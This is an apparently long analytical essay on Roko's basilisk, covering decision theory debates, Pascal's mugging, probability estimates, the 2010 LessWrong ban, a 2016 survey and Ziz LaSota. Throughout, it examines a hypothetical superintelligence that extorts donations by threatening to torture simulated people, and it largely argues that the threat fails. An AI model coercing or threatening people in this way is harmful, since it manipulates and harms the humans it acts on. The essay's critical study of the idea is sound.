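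Yudkowsky compared bluffing to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. A player does best if he convinces the other that he will cooperate if she does, and then defects. She can safely cooperate only if she knows enough about him to rule this out. Yudkowsky thought that two AI systems that knew each other in great detail might be able to rule it out, but that "literally nobody on Earth" knew enough to make a future AI's threat work, even if they were trying to.

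Roko's readers knew much less about the AI than Alice, who knows Bob's code exactly, knows about Bob. They had a description of an AI that might punish them, but the description would fit a bluffing AI equally well. They would be just as afraid whether or not the AI was bluffing, so p would equal q and the AI would have no reason to use resources on punishment.

Players in a prisoner's dilemma also have a reason to make themselves easy to understand, because both can gain from cooperating. But the victim of a threat has a reason to avoid detailed knowledge of the AI if that knowledge would make the threat worth carrying out.

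One weakness of this objection is that a gap between p and q of one in a billion could make punishment worthwhile if the AI gains a billion times as much from a donation as it loses by punishing someone. A LessWrong commenter recalled someone asking Soares whether a superintelligence could push the probability below one in 10²⁴. He answered, "Flatly: yes." But this is an assertion, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate the figure.

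A gap that small could just as easily be in the other direction. If people had a slight ability to detect an AI that really would torture them, they might try harder to stop anyone from building it, as Roko wanted to do. Then q would be higher than p, and the AI would do better not to punish anyone. Anyone who relies on a tiny connection has to show that it favours carrying out the threat.

### Is functional decision theory well defined?

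The argument so far assumes that functional decision theory gives clear answers, but several philosophers doubt this. One of them, Wolfgang Schwarz, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. His *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises both the theory's advice and the reasoning behind it.

Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who knows she will never be in a similar situation again. He thinks she should obviously pay. She might have been less likely to be blackmailed if she were the kind of person who refuses, but she is already being blackmailed and can't avoid that now. He concedes that neither side can prove its view of this case from premises the other accepts.

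A more technical problem is working out what would have happened if the theory had given different advice. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function. If the function's answer is "refuse", then the claim that its answer is "pay" is mathematically false, like a wrong answer to 6,288 + 1,048. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including both that the blackmailer would have sent the letter and that she wouldn't have.

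The theory needs a rule for deciding which conclusions to draw, and nobody has supplied a complete one. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding such a method one of the main open questions. Soares and Fallenstein had also written that no satisfactory account existed.

Schwarz points out that functional decision theory can have strange results because it considers what would happen if everyone who follows it received different advice. He imagines a man who is certain that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably never have been born. He values being alive, even if he is miserable, so the theory recommends having children.

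The claim that people who follow the theory do better also depends on how one measures success. They are less likely to receive a blackmail letter, but if they receive one, they lose more than people who pay. They would also do badly in a world that punished them for accepting the theory. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* gives the example of a government that tortures everyone who accepts it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a world is unfair because it punishes people for how they decide, not for what they do. A reader answers that one can invent such a world for any decision theory. This is a good reply, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't have a formal definition of a fair problem.

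MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, objects that the theory breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which a person who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. The victim with the blackmail letter knows that paying will cost her $1,000 and refusing will cost her $1 million, but under functional decision theory she should refuse.

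MacAskill also argues that the theory is deeply indeterminate. It matters whether two agents use the same decision procedure, but there may be no fact about how similar their reasoning has to be to count as the same. This is a serious problem for Roko's argument, because a person who imagines a superintelligence for a few minutes is not running its code, and the theory provides no way to determine whether her rough idea of it counts as a partial copy.

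The debate over functional decision theory continues. Levinstein and Soares defended the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the two sides as stuck, with neither willing to give up its intuitions about cases like blackmail, and suggests interpreting the theory as an account of commitment.

Roko's argument gets little support whichever side is right. A superintelligence may have no reason to follow a theory like this if the critics are right, and the causal objection then stands. If the defenders are right, the same theory that might lead an AI to threaten people also gives them a reason to refuse, though this leaves open how the AI would treat people who don't refuse.

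### The 2026 posts

In April 2026, the LessWrong user Horosphere argued in a post that Roko's basilisk might work on humans after all. A few months earlier, Horosphere had asked the site's users for a clear reason to dismiss acausal extortion. In a comment on the April post, Horosphere wrote that nobody had really provided a very powerful reason, and guessed that nobody knew one.

Horosphere's version of the AI only has to want to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. Because it doesn't have to be benevolent, this version avoids the objection that a benevolent AI would never torture people, but it has no new way to influence the past.

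Horosphere's main reply to Yudkowsky is that people only need to understand the part of a superintelligence's mind that decides whether to punish them, and that the argument for punishing them is simple. If the argument is sound, a human and a superintelligence could both discover it, just as they could both discover the same mathematical proof.

But the AI has to act on the argument as well as understand it. It could follow each step, notice that people had no way to check what it would do, and decide to bluff. Horosphere answers that if the AI could logically reject the argument, humans would have been wrong to think it sound. That is true, but people first have to know whether the argument is sound, and they can't tell that from its simplicity, particularly when it depends on a decision theory that nobody has fully defined.

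Tailcalled, another user, replied that an AI which starts with causal decision theory would adopt acausal reasoning only for future dealings, as Soares and Fallenstein had argued. Horosphere suggested that the AI might learn about timeless decision theory before becoming superintelligent and then have no reason to return to causal decision theory. Tailcalled answered that learning about a theory doesn't make an agent follow it. Horosphere agreed, but thought the AI could still adopt the theory. Tailcalled's reply shows that greater intelligence doesn't automatically produce an AI that applies acausal reasoning to past dealings, but someone might still build one.

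A third commenter proposed testing the idea by writing a program for an agent that reasons its way into giving in to acausal blackmail, then checking every step. Horosphere objected that no single example would settle the question, because the answer depends on how common different kinds of worlds are. But a worked example would at least show which assumptions the threat needs, and whether a program could make the threat work without reading the other agent's code.

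Horosphere also observed that LessWrong users agree that the basilisk fails but disagree about why. A chain of assumptions with several weak links is naturally open to several objections, and only one of them has to succeed. The disagreement would be worrying, though, if users had started with the conclusion and then looked for reasons to believe it. Yudkowsky says he has kept further objections to himself, and it is reasonable to give those less weight because nobody else can check them.

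Other commenters argued that different possible AIs might make opposite demands, but Horosphere thought the AIs might cooperate.

### Norms among distant agents

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, proposes a more optimistic picture in *Acausal normalcy*. He thinks two distant civilisations could reach an agreement by using short proofs about each other, instead of simulating each other as people often imagine. The simulating may never end if each simulation contains a simulation of the other side, which contains another simulation.

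One way to do this uses a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the claim that two agents both cooperate. Suppose each agent will cooperate if it can prove the statement "if x is provable, then x is true". Call this statement S. The agents can then reason as follows:

1. If x is true, S is true.
2. So if x is provable, S is provable.
3. If S is provable, both agents cooperate, so x is true.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if x is provable, then x is true. This is S.
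5. The agents have now proved S, so S is provable.
6. By step 3, x is true, and both agents cooperate.

The proof takes six lines and needs no simulation, but step 3 relies on knowing how both agents make their decisions. A person who thinks about a future AI doesn't know this, so the proof is no more use to her than a simulation. It therefore doesn't support Horosphere's view that a simple understanding of the other agent is enough.

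Critch also thinks bargaining with one distant agent at a time would be inefficient. A civilisation should instead ask what agents in general would agree to, because many of them might then reward it for cooperating. The agents could agree on norms as well as trades, and refuse certain kinds of trade. He compares this with moral philosophy's long search for principles that everyone could accept. If most of these agents disliked extortion, an AI that tortured humans might lose more than it gained.

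Horosphere doubts that these norms would protect humans. People often leave animals out of their own norms, and superintelligent agents might leave people out for similar reasons. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* is more hopeful, though it compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some of them unfriendly, and acknowledges that the topic is unsettled. A commenter there agrees that AIs probably can't extort humans acausally, but worries about what AIs might do to one another later.

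These ideas rest on guesses about agents that nobody has observed. Critch's norms depend on most distant agents reasoning in similar ways and on enough of them caring about the same things. Kokotajlo's commitment races depend on agents being able to make binding commitments that others can discover. One answer in *Is acausal extortion possible* points out that people don't know whether other possible worlds exist, let alone what happens in them. Someone who doubts the basilisk because it requires too many guesses about superintelligence should be equally cautious about taking comfort from acausal norms.

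### Which links fail

The sixth link in Roko's chain, that people can model the AI well enough for its threat to influence them, fails because nobody in 2010 could tell a real threat from a bluff, and a superintelligence would know this. At most, there might be a tiny connection between the AI's decision and people's behaviour, but nobody has shown that it exists or that it would favour punishment.

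The fourth link, that the AI would find punishment worthwhile, largely depends on the sixth, that people can respond to the AI's real decision. If they can't, the AI gains nothing by punishing them, however much good it expects to do. Only an AI that values punishment for its own sake would then have a reason to punish, which is not what Roko predicted.

The third link, that the AI's decision theory lets a later threat affect earlier choices, is unsupported but hasn't been disproved. It is false for an AI that follows causal decision theory, and it doesn't follow from the AI being intelligent or able to change itself. But nobody has shown that a superintelligence couldn't have a logical decision theory, or that a fully developed version of such a theory would never recommend carrying out a threat.

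Refusing blackmail makes the eighth link, that compliance advances the AI's aims, less likely to hold, because a threat that nobody obeys brings in no donations. If a few people give in, the AI might still gain from threatening everyone, but only if those few could tell that it wasn't bluffing.

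## How probable is the whole chain, and do the stakes make up for it?

RationalWiki's page *Roko's basilisk* criticises the argument by listing twelve things that must all be true, under the heading "Chained conditions are less probable". It adds that each further condition makes the story more compelling but less likely. The rule of probability is correct, but it doesn't show how unlikely the basilisk is. A worried reader can also reply that the punishment would be terrible enough to matter even if it were very unlikely.

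### Burdensome details

RationalWiki credits the general point to Yudkowsky, whose *Burdensome Details* (2007) tells readers to feel each added detail pushing a claim's probability towards zero. The essay cites a 1981 experiment in which 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut federal support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. A wiki entry with the same title adds that every detail needs enough evidence of its own. A detail left open doesn't need that evidence, because the claim then covers all the ways the detail might turn out.

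"A future AI may harm people" covers harm done by accident, out of indifference or on someone's orders. "A benevolent AI will recreate and torture people who knew about it and gave too little" is a far narrower claim. The AI's motive and the recreated victims make the story more frightening, but each needs its own evidence.

When a story becomes more convincing through details nobody has evidence for, it becomes less likely, and the basilisk is such a story. But good evidence can make a story both more convincing and more probable, as the postcard from Lisbon did, so RationalWiki goes too far when it concludes that the more convincing a story is, the less likely it is.

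### Is the list fair?

The table compares RationalWiki's twelve conditions with the eight links in Roko's chain.

| Conditions on RationalWiki's list | Link | Are they separate and necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain can meaningfully model a superintelligence. | 6 | Yes |
| This particular AI has more than a negligible chance of existing. | 1 and 2 | Yes, but the chance partly depends on the other conditions |
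| The AI can work out and simulate a close copy of a person. | 5 | Necessary only if the person has died |
| It has no better use for the resources. It thinks punishing the copy is worthwhile. | 4 | These two overlap |
| Torturing the copy should feel the same to the person as torturing her. It still counts as a copy once its experiences differ from hers. | 7 | These two overlap, and are necessary only if the person has died |
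| It can't also recreate the people it was too late to save. | 8 | Not strictly, though its motive is weaker if it can |
| Any benevolent superintelligence would see that timeless decision theory is true. The theory is a good guide to normal decisions. Acausal trade makes sense. | 3 | These three overlap, and the first two ask for more than the argument needs |
| The argument is worth thinking about even if it all happens in a disconnected universe. | None | No, because the AI could arise in the donor's own future |

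Roko's argument needs only one AI to use the right kind of decision theory, whether or not every superintelligence would discover it. The list also omits the condition that people's donations would help the AI.

Because the conditions overlap, counting them is a poor way to estimate the probability. Someone who vaguely doubts the argument might give every condition a probability of 0.5. She would then get about 0.0002 with RationalWiki's twelve conditions, 0.004 with the eight links, and 0.06 with four premises, the minimum that *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* counts. Her answer varies by a factor of 256 although her opinion of the argument hasn't changed. RationalWiki avoids this mistake because it gives no numbers, but a reader impressed by the length of its list may commit the multiple-stage fallacy.

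A donor needs to know how likely it is that whichever AI people build will punish her for refusing to give, not exactly which AI it will be. RationalWiki also argues that there are so many possible superintelligent AIs that the probability of this particular one is too tiny to think about. By the same reasoning, a homeowner could ignore burglars because there are billions of possible ones, but she has a reason to lock her door if some of them try doors.

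### Numbers for the eight links

The figures in this table are only illustrations, because nobody has a record of similar cases from which to estimate the probabilities of the eight links. Each figure is the probability that a link holds, given that the earlier ones do.

| Probabilities of the links | Probability of the chain |
|---|---|
| All eight at 0.8 | 0.17 |
| All eight at 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Seven at 0.8 and one at 0.01 | 0.002 |
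| Seven at 1 and one at 0.01 | 0.01 |

A reader who finds every link likely should still think the chain improbable. But one badly supported link matters far more than the number of links. Lowering one link from 0.8 to 0.01 reduces the chain's probability about as much as adding twenty more links at 0.8. Making the other seven more likely hardly helps, because the chain can't be more probable than its least likely link.

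Link 6, the assumption that people can model the AI well enough for its threat to influence them, is the obvious candidate for the low figure. According to LessWrong's own wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*, carrying out this kind of threat requires a lot of shared information and trust, which doesn't seem to exist here.

Multiplying separate estimates for each link would be a serious mistake because some links depend on others. For example, the AI has little reason to punish anyone (link 4) unless people can tell a real threat from a bluff (link 6). Suppose link 6 has a probability of 0.01, and link 4 has a probability of 0.8 if link 6 is true and 0 if it is false. The overall probability of link 4 is then 0.008, and so is the probability that both links are true. Someone who multiplies 0.01 by 0.008 gets 0.00008, which is a hundred times too low because she has counted her doubt about link 6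 twice.

Dependence can also make the chain less likely. If the AI can recreate the dead (link 5), for instance, it has less reason to want donations that would bring it about sooner (link 8). A reader who gave link 8 a probability of 0.8 without considering this might lower it to 0.4. With the other links at 0.8, the chain's probability would fall from 0.17 to 0.08.

Extremely low estimates need justifying as well. RationalWiki suggests treating a probability as negligible when the odds against it reach 10³⁰ to 1. Anyone who gives the basilisk such low odds must be almost perfectly certain that the objections to it are right. Suppose the objection to link 6 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being mistaken, and that link 6 would have a probability of 0.5 if it were. If the other seven links each have a probability of 0.8, the whole chain still has a probability of about one in 10,000.

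### Roko's 1 in 500

In December 2010, Roko wrote on LessWrong that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He said they gave people the means to do themselves great harm through a moment's carelessness, though only with a small probability, "more like 1/500 type numbers". That is 0.002, which coincidentally matches the chain with seven links at 0.8 and one at 0.01. Roko didn't say how he reached his figure, and it seems to be a rough impression of the danger rather than an estimate of the eight links.

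A probability of 1 in 500 isn't small by everyday standards. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely take precautions or buy insurance against one-in-a-million risks. Someone who thought she had a 1 in 500 chance of being tortured for not donating would be right to worry. The better objection is that nothing Roko wrote shows that link 6 is anywhere near likely enough to support that figure.

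People can also adjust a made-up probability to suit the conclusion they want. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. The physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility and, when asked what he meant, said 10%. Isidor Rabi objected that 10% isn't remote if it means they might die of it. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi would have said 1% if he had expected this objection, and an even lower number if he had expected Rabi to object to 1%. People who want to dismiss the basilisk and people who fear it face the same temptation.

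### Pascal's wager and the many gods

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a terrible outcome can dominate the calculation even if it is very unlikely. Roko reasoned this way when a commenter on his original post thought even one in a billion was too high a probability for his AI. He asked why the probability should be so small, and added that with 10⁵⁰ lives at stake, the gain from reducing existential risk could make up for even a probability that low.

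This reply is about the benefit to humanity, so it does little to support the threat. An altruist who accepts the figure of 10⁵⁰ lives has an enormous reason to reduce existential risk, and the danger to one donor adds almost nothing. A donor who cares mainly about herself isn't moved by the 10⁵⁰ lives. The threat gives her a reason to donate only if the punishment is bad enough to outweigh its low probability.

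Some people make the stakes argument with higher probabilities. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, quoted in the blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)*, writes that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, whatever happens in the other 99% of cases, unless an opposite possibility cancels them out. He is talking about a 1% probability that someone has good reason to hold. Eight links also multiply to about 1% if each has a probability of 0.56, which may sound cautious, but a reader who chooses 0.56 without evidence has no good reason to hold the result.

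In the best-known stakes argument, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists. If God does exist, they gain eternal happiness, and if not, they lose only a limited amount of time and effort. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it doesn't matter how unlikely God's existence is.

*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* describes the basilisk as a version of this wager for transhumanists, who hope that technology will let people overcome their natural limits. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article in the journal *Implicit Religion*, examines how the basilisk draws on older religious arguments. The basilisk differs from Pascal's wager, though. Roko's donor has to give up all her disposable income, which may be a larger sacrifice than Pascal had in mind. Her only reward is to escape punishment,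 and the punishment is huge but apparently not infinite.

The usual reply to Pascal is the many-gods objection. He considered only a God who rewards belief, but there could also be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest, or one who lets only atheists into heaven. If each of these gods has some chance of existing, belief and disbelief both have infinite expected value, and the calculation doesn't favour either.

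The same objection applies to Roko's argument. In the discussion of the original post, Yudkowsky said that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite demands. RationalWiki gives the example of AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, which hates humanity for creating it and kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures. Someone who expected an AI like AM should try to stop people from building it, and helping to build it might make her a more likely target. According to RationalWiki, Roko himself compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager in 2020 and said the many-gods objection refutes both.

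RationalWiki adds that people tend to give every AI they can imagine a noticeable probability, so the total comes to far more than 1. If someone gives a probability of 1 in 500 to each of 5,000 AIs, only one of which can ever take control, her probabilities add up to 10. She would have to cut them by at least 90% on average before comparing what the different AIs might do to her.

### Pascal's mugging

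The many-gods objection works easily against Pascal because all infinite rewards count as the same size. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) asked what happens when the stakes are finite but enormous. In his example, a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless paid five dollars.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth invented this notation, which quickly produces huge numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

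Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities, where a hypothesis is simpler if a shorter program can describe it. A stranger with magic powers is a complicated hypothesis, so its probability is extremely low. But the stranger can multiply the number of victims enormously by adding one arrow, which makes the description only slightly longer. The stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks, so the AI would hand over the five dollars. Yudkowsky thought this was clearly wrong but couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

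In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells a version with a reward. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money. The mugger then offers 2,000 times as much, but Pascal replies that the mugger is much less likely to keep such an extravagant promise.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers and says he can give Pascal as many extra days of happy life as he likes. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is

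1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

and Pascal gives him the wallet.

Pascal's mistake may have been agreeing to a fixed probability before hearing the size of the promise. When the mugger was offering money, Pascal sensibly lowered the probability as the offer rose. Raising the offer doesn't help the mugger if a promise 100 times larger is at least 100 times less likely to be kept. But Pascal would need a reason to think the probability falls that fast for promises of any size, and he has admitted that the mugger might be telling the truth.

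*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a policy of ignoring blackmail deals with Yudkowsky's mugger but not with Bostrom's, who offers a reward. The policy applies to the basilisk because the basilisk is a threat, but it protects people only from an AI that takes their refusal into account.

### An AI that wants the opposite

The many-gods objection can be tested with numbers. Suppose a donation costs the donor 1 unit and the punishment would cost her 10¹² units. Let p be the probability that an AI will punish her if she refuses to give, and q the probability that an AI will punish her if she gives. Her expected losses are

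giving: 1 + q × 10¹²

refusing: p × 10¹²

The table keeps p at one in a billion and varies q.

| q | Expected loss if she gives | Expected loss if she refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | Give |
| 1 in a billion | 1,001 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.99 in a billion | 991 | 1,000 | Give |
| 1.01 in a billion | 1,011 | 1,000 | Refuse |

If she considers only Roko's AI, she should give. If an opposite AI is exactly as likely, the two threats cancel, so she should refuse and keep her money. But if the opposite AI is 1% less likely, she should still give. She should give whenever p exceeds q by more than one in a trillion. If the punishment were a million times worse, a gap a million times smaller would be enough.

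Yudkowsky recognised that if the probabilities don't cancel exactly, tiny differences between them will determine what the AI does. In the comments on his post, one reader thought that refusing to pay the mugger was as likely to save people as to kill them. He compared it to typing "QWERTYUIOP", which might cause endless suffering if the world is a simulation run by eccentric AIs, but might just as well prevent it. Another replied that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance. A third answered that someone who makes such an outrageous claim, and profits if people believe it, doesn't deserve that trust.

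A donor has less evidence than a mugger's victim, because the AI doesn't exist and hasn't said anything, and any description of its demands is a human's guess. She might still think that AIs are more likely to reward help than to punish it, since most of them would benefit from existing sooner. But an AI that punishes people to influence them has more reason to target those who might give in, so a firm refusal could make punishment less likely.

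We can be unsure which AI is more likely without knowing that they are equally likely, so the many-gods objection doesn't prove that the threats cancel. But a donor who wants to act on the difference between p and q has to estimate each to within about a thousandth of its value. Nobody can do this for AIs that don't exist, and her answer would probably change whenever she thought of another kind of AI.

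She would also have to apply the same reasoning to everything else she could do with the money. For instance, giving it to a group that works on preventing pandemics has a tiny chance of preventing human extinction. As RationalWiki says, she should consider the many hypotheses that are more probable before a single very detailed, improbable one. If she cares about other people, the effects of these alternatives are likely to be much larger than the danger to herself.

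### What to do about tiny probabilities

There are several ways to deal with tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, and each has a drawback. One is to ignore any probability below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests that very small probabilities may violate an assumption behind expected utility theory, which says people should maximise expected value, but it accepts that the choice of threshold remains a bit arbitrary. People often justify using expected values because gains and losses average out over many gambles. That argument gives them little reason to care about an outcome so unlikely that it will probably never happen in their lifetime.

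Ignoring small risks is dangerous when there are many of them. Suppose a driver has a one-in-ten-million chance of dying on each short trip and ignores any risk below one in a million. She will never see a reason to wear a seat belt, although her risk over 10,000 trips is about 1 in 1,000. Whether she ignores an outcome can also depend on how she describes it. If her threshold is one in a billion, she will take seriously an AI with a probability of three in a billion, but if she divides it into ten equally likely versions, she will ignore them all because each falls below the threshold.

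Another approach is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. If a donor treats no outcome as more than a billion times worse than losing her donation, a punishment with a probability of one in a trillion counts for at most a thousandth of the donation, however long the torture lasts. But as harms approach the limit, she has to treat very different ones as almost equally bad, so a million years of torture may count as hardly worse than a thousand. If she applies the limit to other people too, saving a trillion lives may be hardly better than saving a billion. With a limit this high, a mugger could also still succeed, because a threat with a probability of one in a million could count for as much as 1,000 donations.

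An AI might solve the problem by changing its goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Someone who claims to control an infinite universe threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI gives him some resources. Even if the AI assigns his claim a probability of only 10⁻¹², it will give in. It might therefore change its goals so that it no longer has a reason to give in. But it would first have to define blackmail, which Miller and colleagues say is difficult. For example, a negotiator who insists on $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer, while a café that demands $3.95 for a latte doesn't.

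Yudkowsky also considered treating a hypothesis as less probable the more computation it would require. That would defeat a mugger who threatens to simulate a vast number of people. But it would also count against the existence of distant galaxies, since a painted backdrop of tiny lights would take far less computation. And it would do little against the basilisk, which needs to simulate only a few donors.

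The remaining option is to accept the result and let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes determine what we do. This keeps the theory simple and avoids treating any vast harm as negligible, but it makes anyone who does it easy to exploit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that people could control such a person by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers.

The calculation may also have no answer. Suppose someone thinks of a series of possible AIs with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If she donates, the first will do her 2 units of good, the second 4 units of harm, the third 8 units of good, and so on, with the stakes doubling each time. Multiplying each value by its probability gives

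1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

The running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so the donation has no definite expected value. A person willing to consider ever less likely AIs with ever larger stakes can't simply stop at Roko's, because the next one she thinks of may reverse her decision.

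## Who took the argument seriously, and what followed?

Roko's argument frightened some people on LessWrong, but few accepted it. It came to be seen as something the whole community believed mostly because Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject. Later accounts often missed that a person can be afraid of an argument without believing it, or think it risky to publish without thinking it correct.

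### The deletion and the ban

Roko gave the first report of anyone being frightened, writing that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to stay anonymous, was worried enough to have "terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky replied on 24 July 2010, the day after the post appeared. He called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters, and said he was banning the post because it might give people nightmares and might give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone who thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them that way knew the necessary detail.

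Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments and banned further discussion. The ban lasted until October 2015.

On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky said it had always been obvious to him that an AI pursuing coherent extrapolated volition would not torture people, but that he had feared someone might find a variant of the argument that worked. He regarded all such ideas as possible information hazards, meaning knowledge that can harm people. He was also indignant that Roko had published the idea despite thinking it might get its readers tortured. He compared this to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which villains paint a deadly image on walls for passers-by to see.

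This account mostly fits what he wrote at the time, but readers in 2010 could easily have misunderstood him. His comment also said that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". He didn't explain that he was thinking of unknown variants and considered Roko's own version wrong. He later called his outburst foolish and said he should have made this clear.

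Yudkowsky's reasoning also overlooked the harm that deleting the post and banning discussion could do. He thought that reading about the basilisk could benefit nobody, so the probability that it was dangerous didn't matter. But the ban made the argument famous and stopped frightened readers from hearing why others thought it failed. The person who started RationalWiki's page on the basilisk said he did so because LessWrong readers were emailing him about it. They knew the idea was silly but kept worrying, and couldn't discuss it on the site.

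Some readers suspected Yudkowsky of wanting the publicity. Others replied that LessWrong carried no advertising, that the publicity was bad, and that nobody could have predicted such a reaction to one deleted post. The case also doesn't show that deleting posts never works, since, as one commenter pointed out, nobody hears about the posts that moderators remove successfully.

### How the ban became evidence of belief

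A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor wrote that the site's users thought simply knowing about the idea made it more likely to come true, adding, "Yes they really do believe that." LessWrong users couldn't discuss the subject on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years. In July 2014, David Auerbach wrote in the online magazine *Slate* that LessWrong users were "freaked out by Roko's Basilisk".

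In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger objects that Auerbach never established how many LessWrong users believed the argument, if any did. Almost anyone could post on LessWrong, so Roko's post didn't show that other users agreed with it, and the people who commented on it promptly rejected its main points. Bensinger puts much of the blame for the misunderstanding on LessWrong's moderators, because their ban on discussing the argument kept users from explaining what they thought.

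The case against LessWrong was itself a chain of assumptions. Critics assumed that Yudkowsky must have believed the argument because he banned the post, that his readers must have believed it because they admired him, and that people who believed it would presumably give money to his institute. Each step sounds plausible, but a moderator may also delete a post because it upsets people or because he fears a better version of the argument. Even if Yudkowsky had believed it, that would have been evidence only about him.

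Before 2016, people could only guess how many LessWrong users believed the argument. One user thought that fewer than ten did, and that a larger group avoided the topic just in case, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. If so, his ban on discussing it led some people to think there was something to fear.

### The 2016 survey

A 2016 survey of people with some connection to LessWrong included questions about the basilisk. The organisers recruited respondents through a post on the site, *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), so everyone who answered had chosen to take part. Of those asked, 1,521 knew what the basilisk was, and another 158 had heard of it.

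| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%): yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about it? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%): yes, but "only because I worry about everything" | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%): yes, but "only because I worry about everything" | 1,522 (94.5%) |

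About one respondent in five had felt some anxiety, even if only for a moment. That was roughly four times the share who called the argument correct without qualification. On another question, 804 people said they had spent some time worrying about the basilisk, but 535 of them had never worried for longer than about a minute. Eight had worried for more than a month, and for them it may have been a serious problem.

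The 339 qualified yes answers are harder to interpret. Some respondents may have meant that the conclusion follows from Roko's assumptions but that at least one assumption is false, in which case they would see no reason to fear punishment.

Even the 5.1% may be too high. Eight of the 75 people who called the argument correct had also said they didn't know what it was. Surveys always attract some joking or careless answers, and the analyst regretted not asking whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, to see how many people would say yes to anything. But few of the 75 failed a different check. The survey's list of fiction included a story that doesn't exist, and only one of them claimed to have read all of it.

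Only about half of the 75 thought that arguments like Roko's were dangerous because of decision theory, which is how the basilisk is supposed to threaten people. About 36 people, or 2.5% of those who judged the argument, therefore seem to have accepted both the reasoning and the danger. More respondents worried about social effects, such as a cult using the argument or everyone involved looking foolish.

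The survey has other limits. It took place six years after the post, when the most frightened people might have left or preferred not to answer. Only 13% of respondents read LessWrong regularly, while 64% regularly read *Slate Star Codex*, a blog popular with the same community. Only about a fifth first read the argument in Roko's post, and almost as many first found it on RationalWiki. The results therefore describe a wider group of readers in 2016 and can't show how many LessWrong users believed the argument in July 2010.

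Survey respondents who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), and so were those who had ever worried about the basilisk. These figures don't show that the basilisk raised money for the institute, as some suspected, because anyone who takes the dangers of AI seriously is more likely both to donate and to worry about a hostile AI. The most common donation among those who had worried was $10. Few of them can have been trying to satisfy Roko's AI, which would have demanded all their disposable income.

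### Ziz LaSota

The best-known person to have written about such a fear is Ziz LaSota, a blogger who took part in the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, the social circle around LessWrong. News organisations call her followers the Zizians. In *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*, an article for *The New York Times*, Beam (2025) reports that LaSota was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. He quotes her blog, where she wrote that she came to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

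This is nearly the reverse of Roko's argument, because LaSota feared that hostile AIs would punish her for trying to prevent a catastrophe, not for doing too little. Critics of the basilisk use this kind of opposite threat as an objection to it, but LaSota apparently found the threat convincing. Her blog is evidence that she took the idea of punishment by future AIs very seriously, but not that she accepted Roko's version.

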